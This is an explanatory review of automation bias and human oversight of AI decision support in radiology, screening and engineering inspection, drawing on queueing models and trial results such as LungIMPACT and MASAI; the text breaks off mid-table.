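# Human oversight of AI decision support in healthcare and engineering

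## What decision support does and what the human reviewer is for

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help a person make a decision without making it for them. Hospitals use them to examine X-rays, track vital signs and search patient records. Engineers use them to inspect welds and bridges, monitor power plants and review software. The program takes in evidence (images, measurements, records, drawings or code) and shows an expert output based on it. The expert then has to check that output against the evidence, make the decision and take responsibility for it.

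A decision-support output is anything a system shows an expert to inform a decision that the expert still makes. This definition excludes machines that act on their own, such as an autopilot holding an aircraft at a set altitude. Most of the outputs that clinicians and engineers see fall into six kinds.

| Output | Clinical example | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Head scans queued with suspected bleeds first | Warnings about a program's code, sorted by likely severity |
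| Mark | A box round a suspicious area on a mammogram | An outline round a possible crack in a photograph of a weld |
| Alert | A warning that a patient's pulse and blood pressure point to a crisis | An alarm for rising pressure in a plant's control room |
| Summary | One page drawn from a long patient record | A digest of a turbine's maintenance history |
| Score | The estimated risk that a patient has sepsis | The estimated chance that a pump fails within a month |
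| Recommendation | A suggested diagnosis or dose | A suggested manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft |

These kinds of decision support overlap. A score becomes a ranking when someone sorts a worklist by it, and an alert when someone sets a threshold that triggers it. One program can also have several uses. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* suggests four for software that finds cancer in prostate biopsies: a first read that moves suspicious cases forward, a second read to catch missed cancers, triage for busy laboratories, and a quality check. The software could be identical in all four, but the pathologist's position depends on whether they see the output before or after forming an opinion.

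Older instruments mostly gave experts data. A laboratory analyser reports a potassium level, and the doctor works out what it means. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that current clinical systems also supply the interpretation, so a suggested diagnosis or risk estimate enters the doctor's deliberation directly. In engineering, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, described alarm filters and collision warnings as advice added to the data. They assumed that the operator could still see the raw data beside the advice, which is no longer safe to assume.

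### Reordering, emphasising and replacing evidence

Ranking scans keeps them all in the queue and changes only their order. The expert reaches the lowest-ranked scans late, tired, or not at all if the shift ends first. Triage, the sorting of cases by urgency or risk, can also determine how many people review a case, so a low rank may mean one reader instead of two.

Marks and alerts emphasise part of the evidence. When software draws a box on a mammogram, the reviewer can still see the whole image, but the box draws attention to one area. An unmarked area may be normal or may contain something the software missed, and it looks the same on the screen in either case.

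Summaries, scores and recommendations replace the evidence with something shorter. A doctor who reads a one-page summary of a patient's 300-page record won't see the rest unless they have some reason to open it.

Rankings, marks and summaries differ in how much effort the expert needs to see what they leave out or play down. With a ranking, the expert keeps scrolling, and with a mark, the expert looks outside the box. With a summary, the expert has to open another document and search for something the summary may not mention. This effort matters a good deal. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that the harder an automated output is to verify, the more likely people are to trust it unduly.

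Replacement is not always the most dangerous step. No doctor reads a record of several thousand pages before a ten-minute appointment, so a good summary may show them more of the relevant evidence than the full record would. A bad ranking can leave a bleeding patient waiting for hours. The fair comparison is with what the expert would have seen without the system. Some outputs are also hard to classify. An alarm filter emphasises some alarms, but it also replaces a long list with a short one by hiding the others.

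None of the three steps covers information the system never received. For example, if the system has no record that a faulty sensor was replaced last week, checking the output against the system's inputs will not reveal the replacement. Omitted context is information that the system never received, that the output leaves out, or that the output displays where the expert is unlikely to look.

### How often an output is right

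A system that checks for problems can miss a real one (a false negative) or flag one that does not exist (a false positive). Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system finds, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it clears.

Neither number answers the question of an expert with an alert on the screen, which is how likely this alert is to be right. The answer is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the problem:

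positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take an invented system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and give it 10,000 cases.

| Prevalence | Real problems | Found | Missed | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |

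Reviewers experience the same software differently in the two rows. At 1% prevalence, eleven of every twelve alerts are false, so an expert who dismisses them is nearly always right. Skipping the cases without an alert is also nearly always right, because only about one in 900 of them contains a problem. When problems are rare, experts can therefore get into the habit of ignoring both the alerts and everything else, and both habits are harmful in the few cases that do contain a problem.

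Designers can usually raise a tool's sensitivity by lowering its alert threshold, but Alberdi and colleagues note that this tends to produce more false prompts, each of which takes time to examine. They also distinguish the tool's accuracy from the combined accuracy of the tool and its user. The pair's false negatives and false positives can't be calculated from the tool's figures alone, because the expert may dismiss a problem the tool catches or find one it misses.

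### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias means giving an automated output too much weight and other evidence too little. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it.

PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a medication mix-up that is a clear example of a commission error. A patient was due a dose of Dilantin, a seizure drug. The nurse noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen disagreed with the medication record, but trusted the screen and gave the patient long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. Staff found the mistake the next morning, when the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. In other commission errors, the person never looks at the contrary evidence. Showing people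 the evidence can help prevent those errors, but not ones like this, where the nurse had already seen it.

Omission errors are harder to identify from a single incident. A radar operator who overlooks a target that the software failed to highlight might have overlooked it anyway. Showing that the software played a part requires comparing people who have it with people who do not.

The idea and the first comparisons came from aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. *Automation bias* used the term for errors people make when they use an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. The pilots made errors of both kinds.

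In *Automation*, Skitka then reported an experiment for NASA that included the missing comparison group. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator, where they tracked a moving target, pressed buttons as the aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges went into the red. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave directions. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong direction for another six.

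Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it was silent, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors.

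The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. At those rates, the aid would stop helping overall if it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough because people would probably rely less on a worse aid, and because it counts all events equally, which no hospital or power plant could do. Still, an average improvement is weak evidence of safety, because the aid can increase the total number of correct responses while concentrating the remaining errors in the cases where it fails.

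In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated task too little. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, people with too much to do stop checking an aid they know is imperfect because it seems to work without them, which is often a sensible use of limited attention.

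Alberdi and colleagues go further and object to the word "complacency", which puts the fault on the operator. They set out three routes to an omission error:

- The expert searches less of the evidence, perhaps only because false prompts have used up the time.
- The expert treats the absence of a prompt as a sign that nothing is wrong, although the designers never meant it to carry that weight.
- The expert demands stronger signs of trouble before acting without a prompt than they would have demanded without the tool.

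The first route does not involve trusting the tool too much. An expert who distrusts the tool and examines every prompt to rule it out can still run short of time for the rest of the image. Telling that expert to be more vigilant would do little good.

Medical researchers took up the subject more slowly. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, found that clinical decision support improved performance in most studies, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. It linked reliance on decision support to the user's experience, confidence and readiness to trust, and to workload and time pressure. Experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

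### What the reviews of 2025 and 2026 add

Goddard and colleagues wrote about older computer aids. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants in total and found the same pattern among people working with AI. They add some influences, including how well people understand AI and how hard its output is to verify. They also found that explanations of an AI's output, which designers often add as a safeguard, can strengthen misplaced trust when they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals. Because they selected studies about automation bias or over-reliance, their review cannot show how common the problem is in everyday use.

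The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) likewise concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Annotation differs greatly from diagnosis, but the result about effort agrees with what Romeo and Conti report from professional settings.

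Other reviewers are more cautious. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 studies and found that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes do not, often for unclear reasons. Sánchez judges that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Sánchez worked alone and chose the studies by judgement, so another reviewer might have judged the evidence differently. Still, the caution seems right. Automation bias is well established, and some experiments suggest that wrong advice can mislead trained clinicians, but it is much less certain how much harm this does in ordinary practice.

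The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Part of the difficulty is measuring this. A high rate of agreement between expert and system shows very little about it, because an expert who accepts every output also accepts the wrong ones. A high rate of overrides, the decisions to dismiss or depart from an output, doesn't prove that the expert is careful either, since the overridden outputs may have been correct. Researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, and in real work they often find out late or never. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that few reviews have examined these measures in any detail. There is more agreement on what overreliance is. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions mostly treat it as unintentional, and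 as the result of a mismatch between what people expect of a system and what it can do.

### Two purposes of human review

Organisations keep an expert in the process to catch wrong outputs before they do harm and to keep someone answerable, so that a patient, a client or a court can ask a named person to explain a decision. Sánchez writes that others can attribute a decision to a licensed clinician, whereas accountability for algorithmic support is spread across the system's developers, the organisations that deploy it and its users.

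Human review is meant to catch errors and to make someone accountable, but a process can do one without the other. A doctor who signs two hundred AI-drafted reports in an afternoon is accountable for every one and may catch almost no errors. A second program that compares each report with the laboratory values may catch many errors, but it can't be held accountable. Such a program may also rely too heavily on another tool. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit code for security flaws trust the assurances of other analysis software too readily. Legal duties to review often specify who must sign more clearly than what that person must look at before signing.

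Evidence from aviation is mixed on whether the second purpose, accountability, helps secure the first, catching mistakes. When Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel that way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both errors of automation bias as an improper transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the system. The clinician may still be legally responsible, however, without having done the thinking that this responsibility presupposes.

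To catch errors, a reviewer needs something to compare the output with, such as the original image, the full record, a separate measurement, or knowledge of the patient or machine that the system didn't have. A doctor who reads only an AI summary of a patient's record can notice that it contradicts itself or makes no medical sense. But if the summary is plausible and omits an allergy, the doctor's approval adds no new information about whether it is right.

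## Ranking cases and deciding how much review each one gets

Triage affects a case before an expert opens it. By the time a radiologist opens a low-ranked scan, it has already waited, and if its low rank also meant that it was assigned only one reader, nobody will give a second opinion later.

### From a score to a changed queue

In a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding on head scans, triage usually works like this:

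1. A scan arrives, and the software checks whether it is of a type that the software can analyse. Other scans stay in the ordinary queue.
2. The software gives the scan a score for how likely it is to contain a bleed.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the software flags the scan.
4. The flagged scan moves to the front of the worklist, or the radiologist gets a notification to open it next. Everything else waits behind it.

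The threshold discards information, because a scan just below it gets the same priority as one with a score near zero. In *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, Baruah and Rathore (2026) simulated a queue that ordered head scans by their probability of bleeding. The probabilities were calibrated, so about one in five scans scored at 20% contained a bleed. In the simulation, scans with bleeds reached the radiologist much sooner, and the other scans waited only slightly longer.

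Somebody also has to decide which findings deserve priority. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Greater Manchester did this for software that detects 124 kinds of abnormality. Seven hospital trusts ran the software in "shadow mode", where it analysed X-rays without affecting anyone's care. The team compared how often each abnormality appeared in 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer and in 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors. Clinicians then reviewed the results. The final list of priority abnormalities had a sensitivity of 96% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79%, so it would also prioritise about a fifth of the X-rays without cancer. The sensitivity figure is too high for lung cancer patients in general, because the team included only those whose X-rays showed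 a visible abnormality.

### Waiting times with one reader

Suppose one radiologist reads every scan, scans arrive at random, and the radiologist always finishes the scan in hand before opening another. Let S be the mean reading time, r the load (the share of the time that the radiologist is busy) and p the share of scans that the software flags. The average wait before the radiologist opens a scan is:

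- in first-come order: rS ÷ (1 − r)
- with triage, for flagged scans: rS ÷ (1 − rp)
- with triage, for all other scans: rS ÷ [(1 − rp)(1 − r)]

These formulas assume that flagged and unflagged scans take the same average time to read, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. Cobham (1954) derived waiting times for queues with priorities in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, and Virtamo's *Priority queues* gives a short derivation.

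When a new scan arrives, the radiologist is busy with probability r. If reading times are exponential, the scan being read needs another S minutes on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. The expected delay from that scan is therefore rS, which also follows from the more general formula in Technion's *Priority Queues* (2014). A flagged scan must also wait for the flagged scans already in the queue. If flagged scans wait W minutes on average, the ones ahead of a new arrival take an average of rpW minutes to read, so W = rS + rpW. Solving for W gives the formula for flagged scans. An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for every flagged scan that arrives while it waits.

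This example assumes that a scan takes 10 minutes to read on average and that the software flags 10% of scans. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags about that share when 1% of scans contain a bleed.

| Load | First-come order | Flagged scans | All other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 0.8 | 40 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 190 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 210 minutes |

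At a load of 0.8, triage cuts the wait for flagged scans by more than half an hour and adds 3.5 minutes for everyone else. The average wait over all patients stays at 40 minutes, because triage changes the order in which scans are read without adding reading time. In the quiet department, with a load of 0.3, triage shortens the wait for a flagged scan by little more than a minute, because there is hardly any queue.

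Patients whose bleeds the software misses also wait 43.5 minutes. At a sensitivity of 90%, they are one in ten patients with a bleed, and the other nine wait 8.7 minutes. The average wait for all patients with bleeds is 12.2 minutes, almost 28 minutes shorter than without the software, but the patients it misses wait longer than they would have without it. Lowering the threshold for flagging scans would mean fewer missed bleeds but a longer wait for the patients still missed. If the software flagged 30% of scans, flagged scans would wait 10.5 minutes and the rest 52.6.

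Some radiologists interrupt their reading when a notification arrives. In the example with a load of 0.8, flagged scans would then wait less than a minute and the others about 44 minutes, including interruptions. The formulas don't account for any effect of interruptions on the quality of the reading.

### What one hospital gained

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed queueing models of this kind for triage software. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* set out the method and concluded that triage helps most in busy, short-staffed departments.

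Researchers from the FDA and the University of Chicago then checked the theory against hospital records. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, taken before and after the hospital introduced triage software. For scans that showed a clot, the researchers measured the time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

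| | Before | After | Saving (95% confidence interval) | Saving the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

The formulas predict this pattern. A new examination of any type arrived every 2.2 minutes on average during work hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. Much of the gain came from shortening the longest waits. The median wait fell by 13 minutes in work hours, but the time within which the hospital reported 97.5% of these scans fell from about seven hours to a little over three.

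The close match between prediction and observation is less impressive because it depends on an assumed number of radiologists. Thompson and colleagues had no record of how many were available at any moment. The department's radiologists said it was typically three or four, and the predictions in the table assume three. With four, the model predicts a saving close to zero during work hours. At night, one radiologist fewer could have produced a saving of nearly an hour, even with examinations arriving slightly less often. The model convincingly explains why hospitals get such different results, but a hospital needs to know how many radiologists are reading before it can use the model to forecast its own results.

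The study also had no control group, so other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the saving. The researchers had to drop almost a third of the scans because staff had entered completion times by hand, and some of the recorded times were later than the report. They argue that this affected both periods alike.

The turnaround figures don't include patients without a clot, but those patients probably weren't delayed much. Scans with clots made up 15% of the chest scans but only 0.3% of everything in those radiologists' queues, and by the study's figures, the software moved about one examination in 200 to the front. Delays to the rest of the queue become a greater concern as hospitals add more tools, each with its own false alarms.

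### Several tools in one queue

By late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 87 triage devices, most of which look for a single condition. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to departments that use several of these devices at once. Its main example has one radiologist, who takes 30 minutes to read each scan, and three urgent brain conditions: a blocked large artery, bleeding beneath the brain's outer covering (subdural), and bleeding into the space around the brain (subarachnoid).

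Mastrianni and colleagues found that a tool that flagged only blocked arteries shortened the wait for patients with a blocked artery and lengthened it, by a smaller amount, for patients with a subdural bleed. Both effects grew as the department got busier. When a second tool flagged subdural bleeds, those patients also waited less than they would have without any software, and patients with blocked arteries lost little of their gain. The researchers then added patients with subarachnoid bleeds, which neither tool flagged, to the queue. These patients waited substantially longer than they would have without any software. Ranking the flagged conditions by urgency made almost no difference to them, because it only reordered scans that were already ahead of theirs.

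The tool for subdural bleeds analysed the same type of scan that shows subarachnoid bleeds, so when the researchers made it less specific, it flagged some subarachnoid bleeds by mistake and moved them forward. With enough of these false positives, the tool sped up diagnosis for subarachnoid patients instead of delaying it, but subdural patients waited longer. A hospital that replaces such a tool with a more specific one could therefore slow the diagnosis of a condition that neither tool was designed to detect.

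Mastrianni and colleagues had no hospital data to test any of this, because a test would require the diagnosis and timestamps of every case on a reading list. Their example is also somewhat artificial, because they took the subdural tool's accuracy from products that detect bleeding inside the skull in general, which would presumably catch many subarachnoid bleeds by design. But the mechanism doesn't depend on these details, since any urgent condition without a tool joins the unflagged scans.

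This is consistent with Baruah and Rathore's simulation, which found minimal delay for scans without a bleed. Their result is an average over a large group, most of whom could safely wait. A few minutes matter much more to the occasional patient in that group with a different emergency. Hospitals could look for the problem by listing the urgent conditions their tools don't cover and tracking the waiting times for each.

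### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

Reading an image sooner helps a patient only if the next step in their care also happens sooner. The LungIMPACT trial tested this for lung cancer in five National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts in England. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors between July 2023 and December 2024.

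The researchers randomised working days at each site. On half of the days, the software notified the radiology department of every X-ray it considered abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. On the other days it sent no notifications. Whoever reported the X-ray could see the software's findings on all days, so the trial isolates the effect of changing the order in which X-rays were reported and can't show whether having the software is better than not having it.

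| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan, all patients | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ. The trial had enough patients to detect a ten-day reduction in the time to diagnosis, but the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a reduction of a few days can't be ruled out.

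Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, so prioritisation could only have produced a large gain if an earlier report had led to earlier action at every later step. The researchers had some reason to hope for this. In their previous study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Those patients were still in the building when the hospital acted, whereas most patients in LungIMPACT had gone home long before their X-rays were reported, and the hospital had to contact them and find a free appointment. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, quotes Woznitza as saying that the bottleneck is "everything that happens next". England's recommended pathway allows at most 72 hours between a suspicious X-ray and a CT scan. Out of more than 93,000 X-rays, 477 led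 to a scan within that time, split almost evenly between the two kinds of day.

The result probably applies to other places where a report takes a day or two and the steps after it take weeks. It provides little evidence about cases such as a suspected stroke or a clot in the lung, where a doctor is waiting for the report and can treat the patient within the hour.

LungIMPACT also produced an unusually large record of disagreements. The software and the human report differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers re-examined 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511. The other 4,994 included 672 suspected lung cancers and 559 nodules that needed a CT scan. The trial's summary gives 6,750 instead of 4,994, which appears to include the 1,756 disagreements that nobody re-examined. Reporters told the researchers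 that they could dismiss most false positives quickly.

In an analysis they had not originally planned, the researchers grouped the 558 patients with lung cancer by the findings of the software and the human report.

| Software | Human report | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
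| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software classified the X-ray as normal for 55 of these patients, about one in ten. Prioritisation sends such patients to the back of the queue. Human reporters called 22 of the 55 X-rays abnormal, compared with 450 of the 503 that the software had flagged. The difference could be due to automation bias, if reporters looked less carefully when the software found nothing. But some cancers are nearly invisible on an X-ray, and software and humans would both miss those. Because everyone could see the software's findings, the trial can't separate the two explanations.

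An earlier place in the queue did not help the 53 patients whose reporters overruled a correct flag, because the reporters saw no abnormality. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter had clearly made an error, and they plan to examine the rest. An "abnormal" flag can refer to any abnormality, so in some cases the software may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer.

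### Changing the number of readers

Breast screening could make more drastic use of triage. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. If software identified the low-risk mammograms, one radiologist could read those and two could read the rest.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested this with about 106,000 women. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described the design and the interim results for the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The trial randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists always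 saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above they could also display marks on suspicious areas.

The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Radiologists found 244 cancers with the software and 203 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final figures in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

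| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and it met that criterion. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be chance. The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant. It held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is reassuring because harmless cancers are more likely to be of the confined kind. These are very good results for a method that removes nearly half of the readings.

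The trial's results apply to the screening method as a whole, so they don't show whether a second reader would have found more cancers among the women whose mammograms only one person read. In the interim analysis these were 36,815 women, 92% of the AI group. Radiologists found 36 cancers among them, including six among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. To measure the effect of a second reader, the trial would have to compare low-scored women who had one reader with low-scored women who had two. It has no such comparison because the researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms. Counting the interval cancers among the low-scored women would show how many cancers the single readers missed, but not how many of those a second reader would have caught. The overall results could also obscure a loss among low-scored women if there was a larger gain among high-scored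 women, who had two readers as well as the software's marks.

A rough calculation suggests that any such loss was small. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, second readers would have found about 16 more cancers among the 36,815 women. The true number is probably lower, because the software had already moved most of the cancers into the group with two readers. Screening detected 41 more cancers in the AI group as a whole than in the control group. These figures suggest that women benefit overall, although the few who might lose are not the same women who benefit.

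The missing comparison also matters because seeing a low score could make the only reader of a mammogram less inclined to act on a faint sign. Among mammograms scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 they read. The trial's designers showed radiologists the score on purpose, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful automation bias, pointing to the unchanged rate of false positives, but that rate doesn't count cancers that a reader dismissed too easily. They also warn that reliance on the software could grow if people come to regard it as safe.

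The single readers had some evidence that the score lacked. Of the 440 women they recalled for further tests, 114 had reported symptoms such as a lump. Their experience may also have helped. Only the 15 of the 16 radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone, so a programme with less experienced staff can't count on the same outcome. The radiologists also all worked at one centre with one brand of software.

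### Ranked inspection in engineering

Engineers face the same choice when they have more pipes, bridges or machines than inspectors. The queueing formulas apply wherever jobs arrive at random and software sends some to the front. A hypothetical repair crew is busy 90% of the time with jobs that take two days on average. If the crew takes jobs in the order they arrive, the average wait is 18 days. If software marks a fifth of the jobs as urgent, those wait about two days and the rest wait about 22, including any urgent fault the software failed to mark.

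Inspection crews often do not reach the bottom of their list. These lists commonly rank each asset by its chance of failure multiplied by the damage a failure would do. An engineer who takes a low rank to mean that an asset is sound may be wrong, because a badly corroded pipe under an empty field can rank below a fairly good one under a hospital.

Suppose a water company has 10,000 sections of pipe, of which 100 have a serious defect, and can inspect 500 a year. If it chooses them at random, it will find five defective sections on average. If it uses a ranking that puts 40 of the defective sections in the top 500, it will find those 40. The other 60 will be among the 9,500 sections it didn't inspect, and its records for the year will show only 40 defective sections and 460 sound ones, with no sign of the 60 it missed. If it then uses those records to improve the ranking, the software will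 learn mostly about the kinds of pipe it already ranked highly.

The company could sensibly spend some of its visits on low-ranked pipes chosen at random. But a hundred such visits a year would find only 0.6 defects on average, and in most years one or none. The company would need many years of results to estimate how much the ranking misses. Bursts among low-ranked pipes also help measure this, as interval cancers do in screening, but a corroding pipe can hold for decades before it bursts. For bridges, waiting for failures is not an acceptable way to check the ranking.

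A fair test would randomly assign some districts to the ranked list and others to the usual inspection schedule, and count the failures in both. The company should also rank the pipes in the districts that don't use the list, so that it can compare low-ranked pipes that crews skipped with low-ranked pipes that they inspected anyway. MASAI doesn't allow this comparison for mammograms.

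## Marking where to look

After opening a case, an expert still has to find the problem in it. A mark is a box, outline, colour or comment that points to one place within a case, such as a shadow on a mammogram, an echo in an ultrasonic scan of a wing, or a line of a program.

Experts miss problems that are visible in the evidence. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) reports that Dutch breast screening found 6,303 cancers in 2024, and that doctors diagnose about 2,200 interval cancers a year in women whose mammograms had been cleared. Researchers who re-examine the earlier mammograms can see between 17% and 58% of these interval cancers. The range is wide partly because people disagree about what counts as visible.

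Software can find some of what people miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency examinations, of which 176 showed bleeding inside the skull. The three programs flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. A second radiologist found 16 of them, and only the software found the other eight. Many of the software's false marks were easy to dismiss.

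### How a detector makes a mark

A detector for medical images typically works like this:

1. The software searches the image for regions that could be abnormal.
2. It gives each region a score for how closely it resembles the abnormalities in its training examples.
3. It discards every region with a score below a threshold.
4. It draws a mark on each remaining region, sometimes with the score beside it.

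Detectors for engineering data follow similar steps. In an ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound into a part and records the echoes. Simple software marks every echo above a set strength, and newer software learns from examples what a defect looks like. For code, older tools search for known risky patterns, while a language model can read a proposed change and comment on particular lines.

As with alerts, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false marks. For example, a hypothetical detector might be run on 2,000 mammograms, 20 of which show cancer.

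| Threshold | Cancers marked | Cancers left unmarked | False marks | False marks per marked cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | 4 | 200 | 13 |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 2,000 | 105 |

With the lower threshold, the detector marks three more cancers and adds 1,800 false marks. An unmarked mammogram is then even less likely to show cancer, so the radiologist has a better reason to read it quickly, and the one unmarked cancer may get less attention than it would have with a worse detector.

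### How marks change a search

Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, used eye tracking to sort the misses of 17 radiologists into three kinds. In a search error, the radiologist never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, they look at it for less than half a second. In a decision error, they look for longer but still dismiss it. A correct mark on the image is an obvious remedy for a search error, but it may do less for a decision error, because the radiologist has already seen the place and judged it harmless.

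Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tested how marks affect the rest of a search. They tracked the eyes of volunteers who looked for a letter T among Ls, some with marks and some without. In both experiments, people with marks looked at less of the display. In the experiment where the marks showed where a target might be, they also missed more of the unmarked targets than people who had no marks. In the other, where the marks helped to tell targets from lookalikes, there was no clear harm, so searching less of an image does not prove that a person will miss more.

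Rare targets are harder to find even without marks. Kunar, Watson and colleagues, in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), pasted a cancer into some normal mammograms and asked 24 volunteers whether each image contained one. The volunteers missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images contained one, and 10.2% when only 2% did. They also cleared normal images faster when cancers were rare, which suggests that they gave up the search sooner. The miss rates exclude slips that the volunteers noticed and corrected.

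Evidence from clinics is mixed on whether readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a screening service's ordinary work over six months. The readers missed more of them than they did when cancers were common. Other researchers varied how often abnormalities appeared and found little effect on radiologists' accuracy.

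Kunar and colleagues then marked some images with red boxes. In the first of these experiments, another 24 volunteers looked for a cancer they had learned to recognise. Of the images with a cancer, 60% had a box around the cancer, 20% had a box somewhere else, and 20% had no box. The researchers told the volunteers that the boxes could be wrong or missing. In a later experiment, volunteers looked for a range of cancerous and benign masses, which is closer to what radiologists do.

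| Cancers missed when targets were rare | One known cancer | Range of masses |
|---|---|---|
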